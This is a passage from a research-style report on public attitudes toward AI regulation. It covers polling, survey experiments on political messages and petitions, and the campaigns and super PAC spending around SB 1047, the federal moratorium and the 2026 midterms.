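Other polls find smaller gaps. Navigator Research puts support for more regulation at 74% among Democrats and 61% among Republicans, and Eichen and colleagues found 66% and 54% in favour of strict regulation. They also found that party had no significant effect after controlling for race, education, gender, income, ideology and age. Party therefore adds little to what those traits predict. This is limited evidence that the parties agree, because most American conservatives are Republicans and most liberals are Democrats, so controlling for ideology removes much of the difference between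 the parties.

### Who says "too much"

In both rounds of Annenberg's survey, people who had not used AI in the past month were more than twice as likely as heavy users to say the government had done too much. In summer, these non-users were about a fifth of all adults but a third of those who gave that answer. The figures suggest that opponents of regulation are not mainly enthusiasts who use AI constantly and expect great things from it.

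Many of these non-users may have no firm view. In summer, 47% of them had heard little or nothing about AI, compared with 9% of heavy users. Some may also be applying a general dislike of government regulation to a subject they rarely think about.

In spring, 83% of people who expected AI's effect on the country to be very negative said the government had done too little to regulate it, compared with 43% of those who expected the effect to be very positive. But the most pessimistic were also more likely than the most optimistic to say the government had done too much, by 12% to 4%. Combining these percentages with the size of each group suggests that, roughly, a little under half of those who said "too much" expected AI to harm the country and one in seven expected it to do good, which is close to the outlook of the public as a whole.

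Respondents who think AI will be disastrous but complain of too much regulation may distrust the government as much as the technology, or suspect regulatory capture. They may also have misread the question and meant that the government had done too much to promote AI. The centre did not publish a follow-up question that could show which explanation is right.

A campaign about innovation and competition with China would most naturally recruit opponents of regulation who are optimistic about AI. They make up a little over 1% of adults, though that estimate is based on fewer than 20 respondents. Even 1% would be more than two million Americans, far more than a movement needs, so a movement is possible even if polls find few opponents.

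People who like AI also don't necessarily oppose regulating it. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports an October 2026 poll for ABC News and the Washington Post in which 51% of Republicans thought AI was good for society and 47% thought it was bad. Most Republicans still want more regulation. Navigator Research found that even among people who love AI, 57% want more regulation.

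### Choosing between safety and innovation

Someone can support regulation and still care more about innovation than about safety. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, studied this trade-off with a conjoint experiment, in which researchers show people pairs of invented options with randomly assigned features and ask which one they prefer. Random assignment lets the researchers tell how much each feature changes the choice.

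Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed 14,239 adults in December 2025, with at least 2,000 in each of Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each person compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three each for the workplace, policing and warfare. The proposals varied in whether they aimed to strengthen people's safety or technological innovation, whether government authorities or technology firms would develop them, and whether they would apply nationally or internationally.

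People chose proposals that aimed at safety about 12 percentage points more often than proposals that aimed at innovation. That figure understates how often safety won when the two were in direct competition, because in about 43% of pairs both proposals had the same aim. In those pairs, safety proposals could win only half the time. If p is the share of direct contests that safety won, and 56.25% of all safety proposals won, then:

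0.43 × 0.50 + 0.57 × p = 0.5625

This gives p ≈ 0.61. Safety won about six direct contests in ten, and innovation won four.

Someone who cares most about who writes the rules might choose an innovation proposal because a government would develop it, so it does not follow that four people in ten put innovation first. Every option was a form of regulation, so choosing innovation was not opposition to regulation. Even the less popular features had average ratings above the midpoint of a seven-point scale from "strongly oppose" to "strongly support".

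Lundgren and Tallberg report no group that preferred innovation to safety overall, but the preference for safety was weaker among people who saw AI as more of an opportunity than a risk, among those who thought its consequences predictable, and among those who expected to benefit from it. The researchers had registered these predictions before the survey. They had also predicted that left-wing respondents would favour government regulation more than right-wing ones, but the difference was modest, and ideology had little bearing on the choice between safety and innovation.

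In an exploratory comparison, the preference for safety was 8.5 points smaller among 1,632 people with high education, a high income and a professional or managerial job than among 6,446 people with none of these. But the elite group's preference for governments over technology firms was 8.6 points larger. Its members were less willing to let the industry regulate itself, so they would be only partial allies for a campaign against state oversight.

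The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, and modest in India. In China it was too weak to distinguish from chance once the researchers weighted the sample.

### Which traits matter most

Lundgren and Tallberg also asked all respondents how far they agreed, on a scale from 1 to 7, that AI requires regulation. The average was 5.3 overall and 5.4 in the United States. Among otherwise similar people, those who saw AI as a high risk scored 0.63 points higher than those who saw it as a low risk. People with high incomes scored 0.62 points higher than those with low incomes, people with high education 0.66 points higher than those with low education, and people aged 65 or over 0.60 points higher than those under 35. Ideology and trust in government made no significant difference. All the traits together, including country, explained only about 15% of the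 variation between people.

People in the middle of the risk scale supported regulation least, even less than those who saw AI mainly as an opportunity. People with no opinion on whether AI is dangerous may well have no opinion on regulating it either, and the same indifference could explain American non-users' answers.

Income and skill are also important in Britain. In *How political orientation shapes attitudes to AI*, part of the British Social Attitudes series, Sippy, Margetts and colleagues (2025) asked what would make people more comfortable with AI. Laws and regulations were chosen by 72%, up from 62% in 2023. Having basic digital skills raised the odds of choosing laws by a factor of about 1.7, as did having a monthly household income above £1,500. An increase of that size would, for example, raise the share choosing laws from 60% to 72%.

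Sippy and colleagues conclude that these traits matter more than political orientation. That seems correct for the left–right scale, since 76% of the most left-wing third chose laws, as did 70% of the most right-wing third. It is less clear for the libertarian–authoritarian scale, where the figures were 77% for libertarians and 67% for authoritarians, a gap not much smaller than the one for digital skills. Libertarians' greater support for laws may surprise American readers, but in this series the label refers mainly to views on obedience, punishment and tradition, not to a wish for a small state.

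An unticked box is also a poor measure of opposition. Respondents may skip "laws and regulations" because they dislike them, doubt they would work, or would not be comfortable with AI under any conditions.

The table ranks the traits by how strongly they are associated with support for regulation. The order is a judgement, because the researchers asked different questions in different countries.

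| Trait | Link with wanting regulation | Link with saying "too much" (US) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Perceived risk or harm | 0.63 points on a seven-point scale; "too little" ranges from 43% to 83% in the US | 4% of the most optimistic, 12% of the most pessimistic |
| 2. Education, income and digital skill | 0.62 to 0.66 points for income and education; odds 1.7 times as high for digital skill in Britain | Not reported |
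| 3. Party (US) | Gaps of 12 to 24 points; not significant after controls in 2025 | 7% to 9% in both main parties |
| 4. AI use (US) | Non-users 7 to 8 points above heavy users | 13% to 14% of non-users, 5% to 6% of heavy users |
| 5. Left–right ideology | Not significant in seven countries; 6 points in Britain | Not reported |
| 6. Trust in government | Not significant in seven countries | Not reported |

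The order changes for outright opposition, where party makes almost no difference and AI use and pessimism about AI make the most. People who do not want more regulation tend to be satisfied Republicans who use AI at work, while those who say there is too much regulation are more often people who avoid AI and expect the worst of it.

The weak result for trust in government is surprising, because distrust of institutions was among the best predictors of sympathy for the German protests against pandemic restrictions. But the German researchers were explaining support for protest, and people can distrust the state and still accept that AI needs rules. Trust seems to affect whom people want in charge. In the conjoint, respondents with more confidence in their government had a stronger preference for it over technology firms. When Navigator Research asked Americans to name up to three bodies they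 trusted most to regulate AI, 48% chose independent experts, 33% a new federal agency and 21% AI companies, while 17% trusted nobody on the list. AP-NORC found that 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well. People who trust neither party may accept a rule enforced by outside auditors but not the same rule enforced by a state office.

### Which policies people oppose

Support for regulation in general can hide opposition to particular measures. For *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues asked elected officials in American counties, cities and townships about a list of policies, surveying 524 in 2022 and 504 in 2023.

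The only policy to meet strong opposition was a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone that some people propose as a response to AI taking jobs. Opponents outnumbered supporters by 58% to 24%. By contrast, 80% supported stricter data privacy rules, 76% retraining for workers, and 72% regulation to ensure that AI systems are safe, robust and fair. Support was lower for rules on specific uses, at 55% for stricter requirements when courts use AI and 52% for checking hiring systems for bias.

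Opposition among these officials centred on paying people money rather than on making AI safe. But "safe, robust and fair" is easy to endorse because it states a goal without mentioning costs. A question about yearly audits or a delayed release might have produced more objections. Gallego and Kuo's *Preferences over AI Regulation* found that, in six countries, arguments about the costs of regulation usually lowered support more than other arguments changed it.

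The officials' support for regulation also grew quickly. Between 2022 and 2023, as ChatGPT became widely known, the share who thought the government should regulate AI rose from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats. The survey predates the state laws now in dispute, and it sampled local officials rather than the public.

### What the surveys leave out

These surveys measure opinions but rarely cover the predictors of collective action or whether respondents have ever taken part in it. No known study has measured group identification, anger and group efficacy together among opponents of AI regulation.

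Some survey questions come close to measuring opposition to AI regulation. Navigator Research found that 40% of Americans were more anxious than hopeful about AI, but this does not measure anger at the legislators who regulate it. It also found that 21% placed AI among the five issues the president and Congress should focus on, three times the share in December 2025. People are more likely to act on issues they consider important. However, the published figures do not separate people who want Washington to regulate AI from those who want it to block state rules, and the second group may be very small.

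Lundgren and Tallberg's questionnaire included questions about confidence in technology firms, confidence in government and geographic identity, such as attachment to a country. The identity question does not measure attachment to other opponents of AI rules. The closest measure to grievance is expected personal harm, but it covers harm from AI, and an opponent's grievance would be about harm from the rules.

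Annenberg's panel would suit further research, since 93% of the people interviewed in spring took part again in summer. The centre could ask those who say "too much" how connected they feel to others who agree, whom they blame and whether they have done anything about it, then repeat the questions months later to see whether identity or anger came first. It would have to combine several rounds to get enough opponents.

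## Experiments on political messages about AI

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on the effects of political messages about AI, with 11,418 adults in the United States, Germany and Italy. The experiment ended with a real petition. The researchers registered their plans in advance and collected the answers in October and early November 2024.

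A randomly chosen 3,304 respondents read no speech, and the rest read one of three short speeches by an invented politician. In the optimistic speech, the politician predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised not to let "misplaced fears" stop technology. In the pessimistic speech, the politician predicted fewer jobs, lower wages and gains for "tech tycoons", and promised to protect workers. The balanced speech combined both predictions and both promises. All respondents then said whether politicians should intervene on automation and AI, gave reasons, and chose policies from a list of nine. They could also pick one of three Change.org petitions, which made the same arguments as the speeches.

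The optimistic petition is only a proxy for opposition to AI safety rules. It asked policymakers to promote automation and AI, which a government could do with subsidies while also requiring audits. The speeches and petitions were about jobs, and none mentioned testing, accidents or delayed releases. The fieldwork also took place well before AI became prominent in the 2026 US election.

### What the speeches changed

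Among respondents who read no speech, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. About 45% said they would sign a petition, with 17% choosing the pessimistic one, 16% the balanced one and 12% the optimistic one. The table shows how many percentage points higher or lower each figure was among people who read a speech.

| Outcome | Optimistic speech | Balanced speech | Pessimistic speech |
|---|---|---|---|
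| Wants politicians to intervene | −2.6 | +4.0 | +6.7 |
| Gives job losses as a reason | −2.9 | +5.5 | +12.1 |
| Would sign any petition | −3.0 | −3.5 | +0.8 |
| Would sign the optimistic petition | −1.3 | −3.4 | −0.9 |
| Would sign the balanced petition | +0.6 | +1.3 | +0.8 |
| Would sign the pessimistic petition | −2.3 | −1.4 | +0.9 |

In the four petition rows, any change smaller than two points could easily be due to chance.

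Opinions moved in the direction of the speech. The optimistic speech also made people 8.3 points more likely to give a pro-market reason for their answer. It did not make them more likely to sign the optimistic petition, and the 95% confidence interval of about −2.9 to +0.3 points rules out all but a tiny gain. But it did make them less likely to sign the pessimistic petition. That could help a campaign against regulation, which can win by discouraging its opponents as well as by recruiting supporters.

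Support for particular policies matched the speeches' arguments less closely. All three speeches, including the optimistic one, slightly raised support for constraints on large technology companies, a category that covered stricter regulation of AI and social media. The increases were borderline statistically significant. Reading about AI may make people want more done about it, whatever the speaker recommends.

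The design makes the fall in willingness to sign harder to interpret. People who read a speech had to answer questions about it correctly before continuing, while the comparison group did neither. Some readers may have been tired of the survey by the time they reached the petitions. Comparing the speeches with one another avoids this problem, and people who read the pessimistic speech were about four points more willing to sign something than people who read the optimistic one. The pessimistic speech may therefore have mobilised people, with the extra work hiding the effect.

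Battiston and colleagues also repeated the analysis without people who made three or more mistakes on the questions, and the effects roughly doubled. They suggest that the main results may understate how much political messages can affect people. However, the comparison group was asked no questions, so this filter removed careless people only from the groups that read a speech. The larger effects could partly reflect the kind of people who remained in those groups.

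Some groups responded differently from the average. The pessimistic speech raised willingness to sign the pessimistic petition by 7.7 points among people over 65 and by 5.2 points among people not in work, education or training. The researchers tested many subgroups, so some differences will have arisen by chance, but the result for older people is about four times its standard error. The paper's subtitle, which states that politicising AI reduces mobilisation potential, is too broad, because the pessimistic speech did not reduce mobilisation overall and increased it among some of the people who had most reason to feel vulnerable.

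Willingness to sign also fell most in the United States, by about five points after either the optimistic or the balanced speech. In Germany and Italy it fell by one to three points, and the true change could have been zero. However, the samples are too small to show that the effect really differed between countries.

None of the effects on policy opinions lasted. When the researchers questioned 2,991 of the respondents again about two months later, those who had read a speech and those who had not gave similar answers. Each reader saw only one speech, so the experiment did not test the effect of repeating a message, as real campaigns do.

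### Saying and signing

Almost 43% of all respondents said they would sign a petition, but only about 3%, or 320 people, signed one on the website. The balanced petition received 52% of these signatures, the pessimistic one 36% and the optimistic one 12%.

People who promised to sign the optimistic petition were the least likely to go on to sign it. The table shows estimates of how many people promised to sign each petition, based on the comparison group's choices and the effects of the speeches.

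| Petition | Said they would sign | Signed | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | about 1,900 | about 166 | 9% |
| Pessimistic | about 1,800 | about 115 | 6% |
| Optimistic | about 1,200 | about 38 | 3% |

About a quarter of the people who promised to sign a petition chose the optimistic one, but they supplied only an eighth of the signatures. With 320 signatures, chance alone is unlikely to explain a gap that large. About one respondent in 300 signed the optimistic petition, so counting promises would have overestimated its active support thirtyfold.

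Some of the gap arose because the polling company did not allow a link to Change.org next to the question, so respondents had to finish the survey and then go to another website to sign. That would have reduced signatures for all three petitions, but does not explain why the optimistic petition lost the most.

Expectations about other people may help to explain this result. In the follow-up survey, respondents, including those who had chosen the optimistic petition, expected it to attract far fewer signatures than the balanced and pessimistic ones. Someone who thinks few others will sign has less reason to believe that signing will achieve anything, which is essentially low group efficacy. Respondents also associated the balanced petition most with happiness and political correctness and least with anger and fear, so it may have been the easiest to support in public. Both explanations are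 tentative, because the researchers measured these beliefs months after the choice and did not vary them.

The researchers could not match signatures to survey answers, so the experiment cannot show whether any speech changed how many people signed. They also added about 30 fake signatures to each petition in each country so that respondents would not worry about being identified. The 320 signatures must exclude these, since the optimistic petition alone would have had about 90 of them.

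Battiston and colleagues calculate that 3% of the population would amount to 6.8 million signatures in the United States. This assumes that someone would ask every adult directly, as the paid survey did, whereas most petitions never reach most people.

### Did the speeches reduce polarisation?

The researchers concluded that political messages about AI reduce polarisation, which they measured with an index:

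polarisation = 4 × optimistic share × pessimistic share

The index is four times the product of the optimistic and pessimistic camps' shares of the people who chose a petition or expressed a view. It is 1 when each camp has half the people and 0 when either camp is empty. For the comparison group's petition choices, the index is 4 × (12/45) × (17/45), or about 0.40. The balanced speech lowered it by 0.095 and the optimistic speech by 0.037, while the pessimistic speech raised it by 0.013. For signatures on Change.org, the index was about 0.17, roughly half its value for the opinions people had expressed before reading anything.

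Much of the fall on Change.org reflects the weakness of the optimistic side. If every signature had gone to the pessimistic petition, the index would have been zero, even if the signatories loathed everyone who disagreed with them. The index does not measure hostility between the camps, which matters more than their relative size in social identity explanations of conflict.

Better evidence of moderation is that each speech weakened existing views more than it reinforced them. The optimistic speech reduced demand for intervention only among people who had been pessimistic about AI and jobs. The pessimistic and balanced speeches raised concern about job losses mostly among people who had been optimistic.

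This differs from the online experiments on opinion-based groups, where seeing that others shared an opinion made people's views more extreme. The difference makes sense because the speeches came from one unnamed politician and readers did not learn who agreed with them. A speech by a known party leader, or one shared in a group of like-minded people, might have the opposite effect.

Battiston and colleagues use the results to explain why politicians had said so little about AI. They argue that parties look for divisive issues, but most voters hold moderate views about AI, and nobody knows who will gain or lose from it in the long term. They also cite earlier research in which promises to protect workers were less effective when the threat was automation than when it was immigration or offshoring.

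This is a plausible account of the silence in 2024, but the experiment did not test it. The researchers did not vary how uncertain AI's effects seemed or ask politicians what they expected to gain. Some of their figures also count against it, since 64% of people wanted intervention and 45% were willing to sign something before any politician had tried to persuade them. AI then became an issue in the 2026 election, which suggests that moderate public opinion does not keep an issue out of politics when companies and donors have reasons to raise it.

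The optimistic speech also lacked much of what theories of collective action predict will mobilise people. The speaker named no opponent, described no injustice, and appealed to the whole nation. Actual campaigns against AI rules complain about particular laws and the politicians behind them. A speech accusing legislators of punishing small developers would be a fairer test of whether grievance mobilises people, although it might still fail to produce signatures.

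### Threats to people's own jobs

The speeches described effects on the economy as a whole and did not significantly change how likely respondents thought they were to lose their own jobs. Other researchers have tested whether a more personal threat makes people want restrictions.

Heinrich and Witko (2025), in *Self-interest and preferences for the regulation of artificial intelligence*, gave people news about how technology would affect either routine or white-collar work, while a comparison group read unrelated material. They expected the news to increase support for regulation, especially among people whose own type of job it described. The average effect was modest, but people who knew more about technology responded strongly and in the expected direction.

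That result is some evidence against the idea that technical knowledge makes people oppose AI rules. Lundgren and Tallberg likewise found that people who knew more about AI were more supportive of regulating it. Neither study isolates the effect of knowledge, because knowledgeable people differ in other ways, such as education and occupation. But both give some reason to expect that many programmers would want more rules if they saw news about AI taking their jobs.

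Seeing AI do part of their own job seems to affect workers' attitudes to restricting technology in particular. In the unpublished *What If You See It?* (2025), Anelli, Colantone, Gallego and Stanig showed workers videos of language models performing the most frequent core task of their occupation. According to Battiston and colleagues, the videos affected support for policies that restrict technology, such as an automation tax and AI regulation, but not support for ordinary redistribution.

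Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024), in *Rage Against the Machine?*, randomly assigned some of a sample of 1,041 working-age British adults to use generative AI. Using it made participants more positive about the technology and did not make them feel that their jobs were at greater risk, but it also increased their support for progressive social policy. This gives little reason to think that companies can create opponents of government intervention by offering free access to their AI products, although social policy is not the same as AI regulation.

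All of these experiments concern people whom AI might harm. People who join a campaign against a safety rule may instead fear that the rule will harm their work, for example by making open-source models scarce. No known experiment has told developers about such a threat and measured what they did next.

### Arguments against regulation

*Public Support for technology regulation* (Kuo and Gallego, 2023) tested arguments against regulation in spring 2023 on about 3,500 people in each of Germany, France, Italy, Sweden and Poland. Respondents rated six policies, such as giving workers more power over the adoption of new technology, or raising taxes and regulation on firms that replace staff with software. One random group read only the policies. A second also read whom each policy would protect, a third read its economic cost, and a fourth read both.

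The arguments about economic cost varied by policy. Respondents read that the policy on workers' power could slow growth and make their country less competitive, and that others could raise prices or worsen service. These arguments lowered support by more than the arguments about protecting workers raised it. When people read both, the effects added together, so support fell overall.

The argument that regulation will slow growth resembles what opponents of AI safety rules say about innovation and China. Its success suggests that opponents can reduce support for a rule without first persuading people that AI is harmless. But Kuo and Gallego deliberately left out rules with non-economic purposes. Someone unwilling to give up higher growth to protect checkout jobs might still give it up to prevent a mass-casualty attack, and the experiment did not test that choice.

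The later survey by Gallego and Kuo covered topics closer to AI safety regulation. In 2024 they asked people in China, Germany, India, Japan, Britain and the United States about security, misinformation, data privacy and discrimination as well as jobs. Arguments about cost also usually had the largest effect in this survey, but arguments about AI's risks and about alternatives to government could change support too in most of the countries.

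In the five-country experiment, people whose jobs were at greater measured risk from technology were not clearly more supportive of regulation, and telling them that a policy would protect vulnerable workers did not clearly affect them more than it affected others. People who felt at risk were somewhat more supportive. This fits the idea in relative deprivation theory that felt disadvantage matters more than objective disadvantage. It also means that a campaign could not easily identify receptive people by their jobs.

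These experiments measured agreement with a policy, not willingness to join a campaign against it.

### Messages that ask people to act

Changing people's opinions and getting them to act may require different messages. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had 14,779 British adults talk with an AI chatbot in two experiments, reported in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*. The researchers instructed the chatbot to persuade each person to sign one of several real petitions, on subjects such as child poverty, nuclear weapons and voting reform. A comparison group talked about a neutral subject. People counted as signing only if they submitted their name and email address on the petition site.

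The conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. The political speeches changed willingness to sign by at most 3.5 points in the full sample. One reason for the difference is probably that the chatbot asked people to sign a particular petition in a conversation lasting about seven minutes, whereas the invented politician asked for nothing. People could also sign the petition immediately through the survey.

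In the second experiment, the researchers compared eight strategies, three of which resemble the predictors in the social identity model of collective action (SIMCA). One aimed to provoke empathy and moral outrage, as grievance does. Another encouraged people to see themselves as people who act on their values. A third gave evidence that individual actions produce results, which is close to participative efficacy. All three raised signing by about 16 to 21 points, as did strategies with no obvious connection to SIMCA, such as helping people plan when and how to sign. Combining all the strategies raised signing the most, by 23.7 points.

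This is not a test of SIMCA, because the identity strategy concerned a person's view of herself rather than her membership of a group, and none of the strategies aimed to convince people that their group could win. The small differences between the strategies' effects suggest that, for an easy act such as signing, getting someone's attention and asking directly may matter more than the motive the message appeals to. Resource mobilisation theory would predict much the same.

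The strategies that changed opinions most differed from those that produced the most signatures. Giving people facts about the issue was among the most effective ways to increase support for a petition, but the least effective way to get people to sign it. Across the 15 versions of the chatbot in the first experiment, the correlation between the effects on support and signing was 0.05. With so few versions, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5, so the finding that facts increased support more than signing is firmer evidence.

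The conversations changed opinions mostly among people who did not already support the petition, and increased signing mostly among people who did. Hackenburg and colleagues interpret this as the difference between persuading and mobilising. In a campaign against AI rules, arguments about costs might persuade more people to dislike a rule, while direct requests would be more likely to get signatures from people who already dislike it. However, none of the petitions opposed a safety rule, and the most relevant one asked for less use of facial recognition. The participants were also paid to keep talking, whereas most people can close an advertisement.

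No known experiment has given opponents of AI safety rules a message about group efficacy and then recorded whether they acted. One obstacle is the sample size required. If 3% of opponents would sign a petition without the message and 4% with it, researchers would need about 5,300 opponents in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If opponents make up 8% of adults, filling both groups would mean screening more than 130,000 people. Placing the petition inside the survey, as Hackenburg and colleagues did, should raise the number who sign and make the effect of a message easier to detect.

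## Campaigns against AI rules and who took part in them

Researchers wrote the messages in those experiments, whereas actual campaigns against AI rules have left records such as consultation responses, open letters and election filings. These records often show who acted and who paid, but rarely why people took part.

### Europe's consultation of 2020

Between February and June 2020, the European Commission invited anyone to comment on its plans for what became the EU AI Act. Of the 1,216 responses, 132 came from people who said they were private citizens. Some of the 460 respondents who gave no identity may also have been citizens, but even if all of them were, the total would be only 592 in a union of about 450 million people.

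Organisations in the EU sent another 505 responses, about 40% of them from businesses and their associations. The Commission asked how important it was for the law to impose six kinds of requirement, including human oversight, record-keeping and clear rules on liability. On a scale from 1 to 5, businesses averaged 4.2, academic institutions 4.5 and non-governmental organisations 4.7. Technology firms averaged 4.1, too close to other businesses' 4.2 to show a real difference. Businesses therefore wanted lighter rules than the other groups, but on average they still favoured binding ones. The gap was wider in countries with a stronger commercial AI industry.

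A company can safely agree that human oversight is important and still lobby against the clause that requires it. More was at stake by June 2023, when the European Parliament adopted its final position on the AI Act. About 150 business executives then signed an open letter asking for laxer rules.

### The campaign against SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener introduced California's SB 1047 in February 2024. The state Senate passed it 32 to 1 in May, and most of the public opposition came after that vote. Google told legislators that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). Meta and Microsoft also sent long letters. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* reports that every large AI company either lobbied against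 the bill or belonged to a trade association that did. However, members of an association do not always share its position. Anthropic offered to support the bill if legislators amended it.

Investors tried to recruit other people to oppose the bill. Andreessen Horowitz set up a website, stopsb1047.com, with a form letter for Californians to send to their representatives. There is no known count of how many people sent it. The startup incubator Y Combinator organised a letter, signed by more than 130 founders, which claimed that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Wiener called this "categorically false". The bill made it perjury to lie to the state about a model's design or testing, which is a different offence. Founders who believed the claim would still have had a strong grievance against the bill.

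Some opposition to SB 1047 did not depend on lobbyists. Open-source developers objected to the bill in person at a town hall that Wiener attended at GitHub, Microsoft's software-sharing site. Wiener later thanked members of the open-source and AI communities for criticisms that led to amendments.

The fullest public record of individual opponents is an *Open Letter* that asked Governor Newsom to veto the bill. It lists 228 signatures from 224 people, since four are duplicates. Going by the job titles they gave, about 80 were founders or chief executives, 18 were academics or students, and 14 worked for think tanks, trade associations or advocacy groups. Most of the others were engineers, researchers, managers or investors, including three from Andreessen Horowitz and its cryptocurrency arm. Two described themselves as retired.

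Many signatories seem to have heard about the letter from colleagues. Seven worked for the image-generation company Black Forest Labs, six for the software company Kindo and five for the Abundance Institute, a think tank. Some of them appear next to one another on the list. Pliskin and colleagues found that invitations from friends helped predict what activists would do, and invitations at work may have had a similar effect on signatories.

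Some signatories added messages that show signs of both identification and grievance. A scientist at the software company Autodesk, speaking for people in the technology industry, asked Newsom to "have our back". The founder of a small startup wrote that free models were its only way to compete with large companies. The founder of Nous Research, which develops open-source models, said the company had begun moving its offices out of California. Several signatories called the bill regulatory capture. Others were milder. One, who worked at Together AI, wrote that he was "not dogmatic on these issues" but thought the bill premature.

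Most of the messages predicted bad consequences, such as lost innovation or departing companies. Fewer argued from principle, for example that the state should regulate harmful uses of AI rather than the tools themselves. This could mean that moral conviction mattered less to the signatories than practical consequences, or that they thought a governor would care more about the economy. The signatories also had reason to think they could win, since Newsom had publicly warned legislators against overreach. But the letter doesn't include people who disliked the bill and did nothing, so it cannot show whether signatories were angrier or more confident than other critics.

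Nearly everyone on the list worked in or near technology, so occupation affected who joined the dispute, but it did not determine which side they took. The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill, while Yann LeCun and Fei-Fei Li opposed it. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) also lists Elon Musk and Hollywood unions among the supporters and the Democratic politicians Nancy Pelosi and Ro Khanna among the opponents, though it wrongly counts OpenAI as a supporter. This split is roughly what McGarty and colleagues' idea of opinion-based groups would predict. Wiener told Fortune (2024) that he had not appreciated "how toxic the division is", and compared the two sides to the rival gangs in *West Side Story*.

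Only a few hundred opponents are on record by name, while polling cited by Transformer put support for the bill among Californians at 77%. Landon Klein of the Future of Life Institute told Pluribus News that the industry had activated a network of AI companies, producing a campaign out of proportion to public opinion. His organisation backed the bill, but the signatures fit his description. Lovely, another critic of the campaign, describes in *Lies and deception* how prominent opponents cited one another. Pelosi cited Li and several members of Congress, and OpenAI then cited Pelosi. A small number of well-placed people can therefore look like a broad consensus. Their effect on Newsom's veto is uncertain, because his stated reason, that the bill covered only the largest models, was not the campaign's main complaint.

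### The attempt at a ten-year moratorium

In May 2025, the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Technology companies and investors had lobbied for such a ban. On 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill.

The most visible campaigning came from people who wanted to keep state AI laws. Forty state attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress against the moratorium on those laws, and so did 17 Republican governors. No known petition or open letter shows comparable support for the moratorium among ordinary people.

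The Senate vote to remove the moratorium makes its supporters look more isolated than they were. Ted Cruz, its leading advocate there, voted for removal after a compromise had collapsed and defeat was certain. The result shows that the campaign had too few allies to win, but it is a poor measure of how many senators wanted some form of federal pre-emption.

### Leading the Future and the 2026 midterms

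Leading the Future launched in August 2025, the month after that defeat. It opposes regulations that "unduly constrain or delay AI development", according to Reuters. That wording would allow it to accept some rules, and the group says it wants a national framework. Its affiliate Think Big spends money on Democratic candidates, and another affiliate, American Mission, spends money on Republican ones. The nonprofit Build American AI tries to recruit the public.

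Very few people supplied the money. In *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, Koltai (2026) used federal filings to trace $125 million to Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, Andreessen Horowitz and the firm's two founders. Other known donors include Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, and the investor Ron Conway.

Totals for the group differ because they count different things. The table combines Bloomberg's post-election count, published by NDTV Profit, with figures from filings reported in Koltai's article, Newsmax and Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises an analysis by The Intercept.

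| Amount | What it counts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| $140 million | Money donors had promised | NDTV Profit |
| $125 million | Money received | Koltai |
| $75.5 million | Money received by 31 March 2026 | Newsmax |
| At least $54 million | Spending on the midterms | NDTV Profit |
| About $52 million | Payments by the main committee, including $20 million to each affiliate | Koltai |
| $7.4 million | Spending on general-election races by 26 October | Bot Mutiny |

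Adding the main committee's payments to its affiliates' spending would count the same money twice. Reuters reported in October that the Brockmans had given $25 million and that Andreessen Horowitz and its founders had given $50 million, but those sums match the March total, so they were probably out of date. The filings are also incomplete, because the network routed more than $30 million through new companies registered in Delaware. A watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

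Public First, the rival network, says it spent more than $63 million. That figure is harder to check because the network's central nonprofit, Public First Action, does not have to disclose its donors or spending. Koltai found about $24 million in payments from the nonprofit to three affiliated super PACs. Anthropic is the nonprofit's largest known donor, but *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the company barred its money from being spent on elections, so its $40 million cannot simply be counted as campaign spending.

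#### The race against Alex Bores

Both networks spent most heavily on one Democratic primary in New York. By February, Think Big had spent $1.1 million against Alex Bores, the assemblyman who co-sponsored the RAISE Act, and the total later passed $8 million. Public First spent $15 million to support him. The combined total of about $23 million is slightly more than the $21.3 million Sledge found in filings, perhaps because Public First's figures include spending that the filings do not. Bores lost to Micah Lasher in June.

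The better-funded side lost, so money alone does not explain the result. The advertisements against Bores attacked his work for Palantir, so the result does not show that voters rejected AI regulation either. Bores told The Intercept that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

The race also cost Leading the Future further donations. Bloomberg reports that Brockman backed out of a second $25 million donation after strong objections from OpenAI employees, and that Conway said he would not give again. The employees acted collectively in favour of stricter rules, even though their employer might have benefited from weaker ones.

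#### Wins in safe seats

Voters elected 41 of the 48 congressional candidates that Leading the Future backed, with two races still undecided when Bloomberg counted. Many were running in safe seats. As a hypothetical example, if 40 of the 48 each had a 95% chance of winning and the other eight each had a 50% chance, about 42 would win even if the group's money changed nothing. The group's success rate is therefore a poor measure of its influence.

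Leading the Future's riskier choices did badly. The Republican senator Darline Graham lost in South Carolina despite about $4.1 million in support. Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina and Aaron Flint in Montana also lost after receiving more than $500,000 each, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. Ten of the 17 candidates that Public First backed won, including Wiener, who will enter Congress. The two groups' success rates are comparable only if their races were equally close.

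Sledge calculates that 5% of the AI networks' direct spending went to contested general-election races. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, says that nearly three-quarters of the money went to competitive races. Most of the difference probably arises because White also counts the cryptocurrency industry's spending, which included more than $64 million on one Senate race in Ohio.

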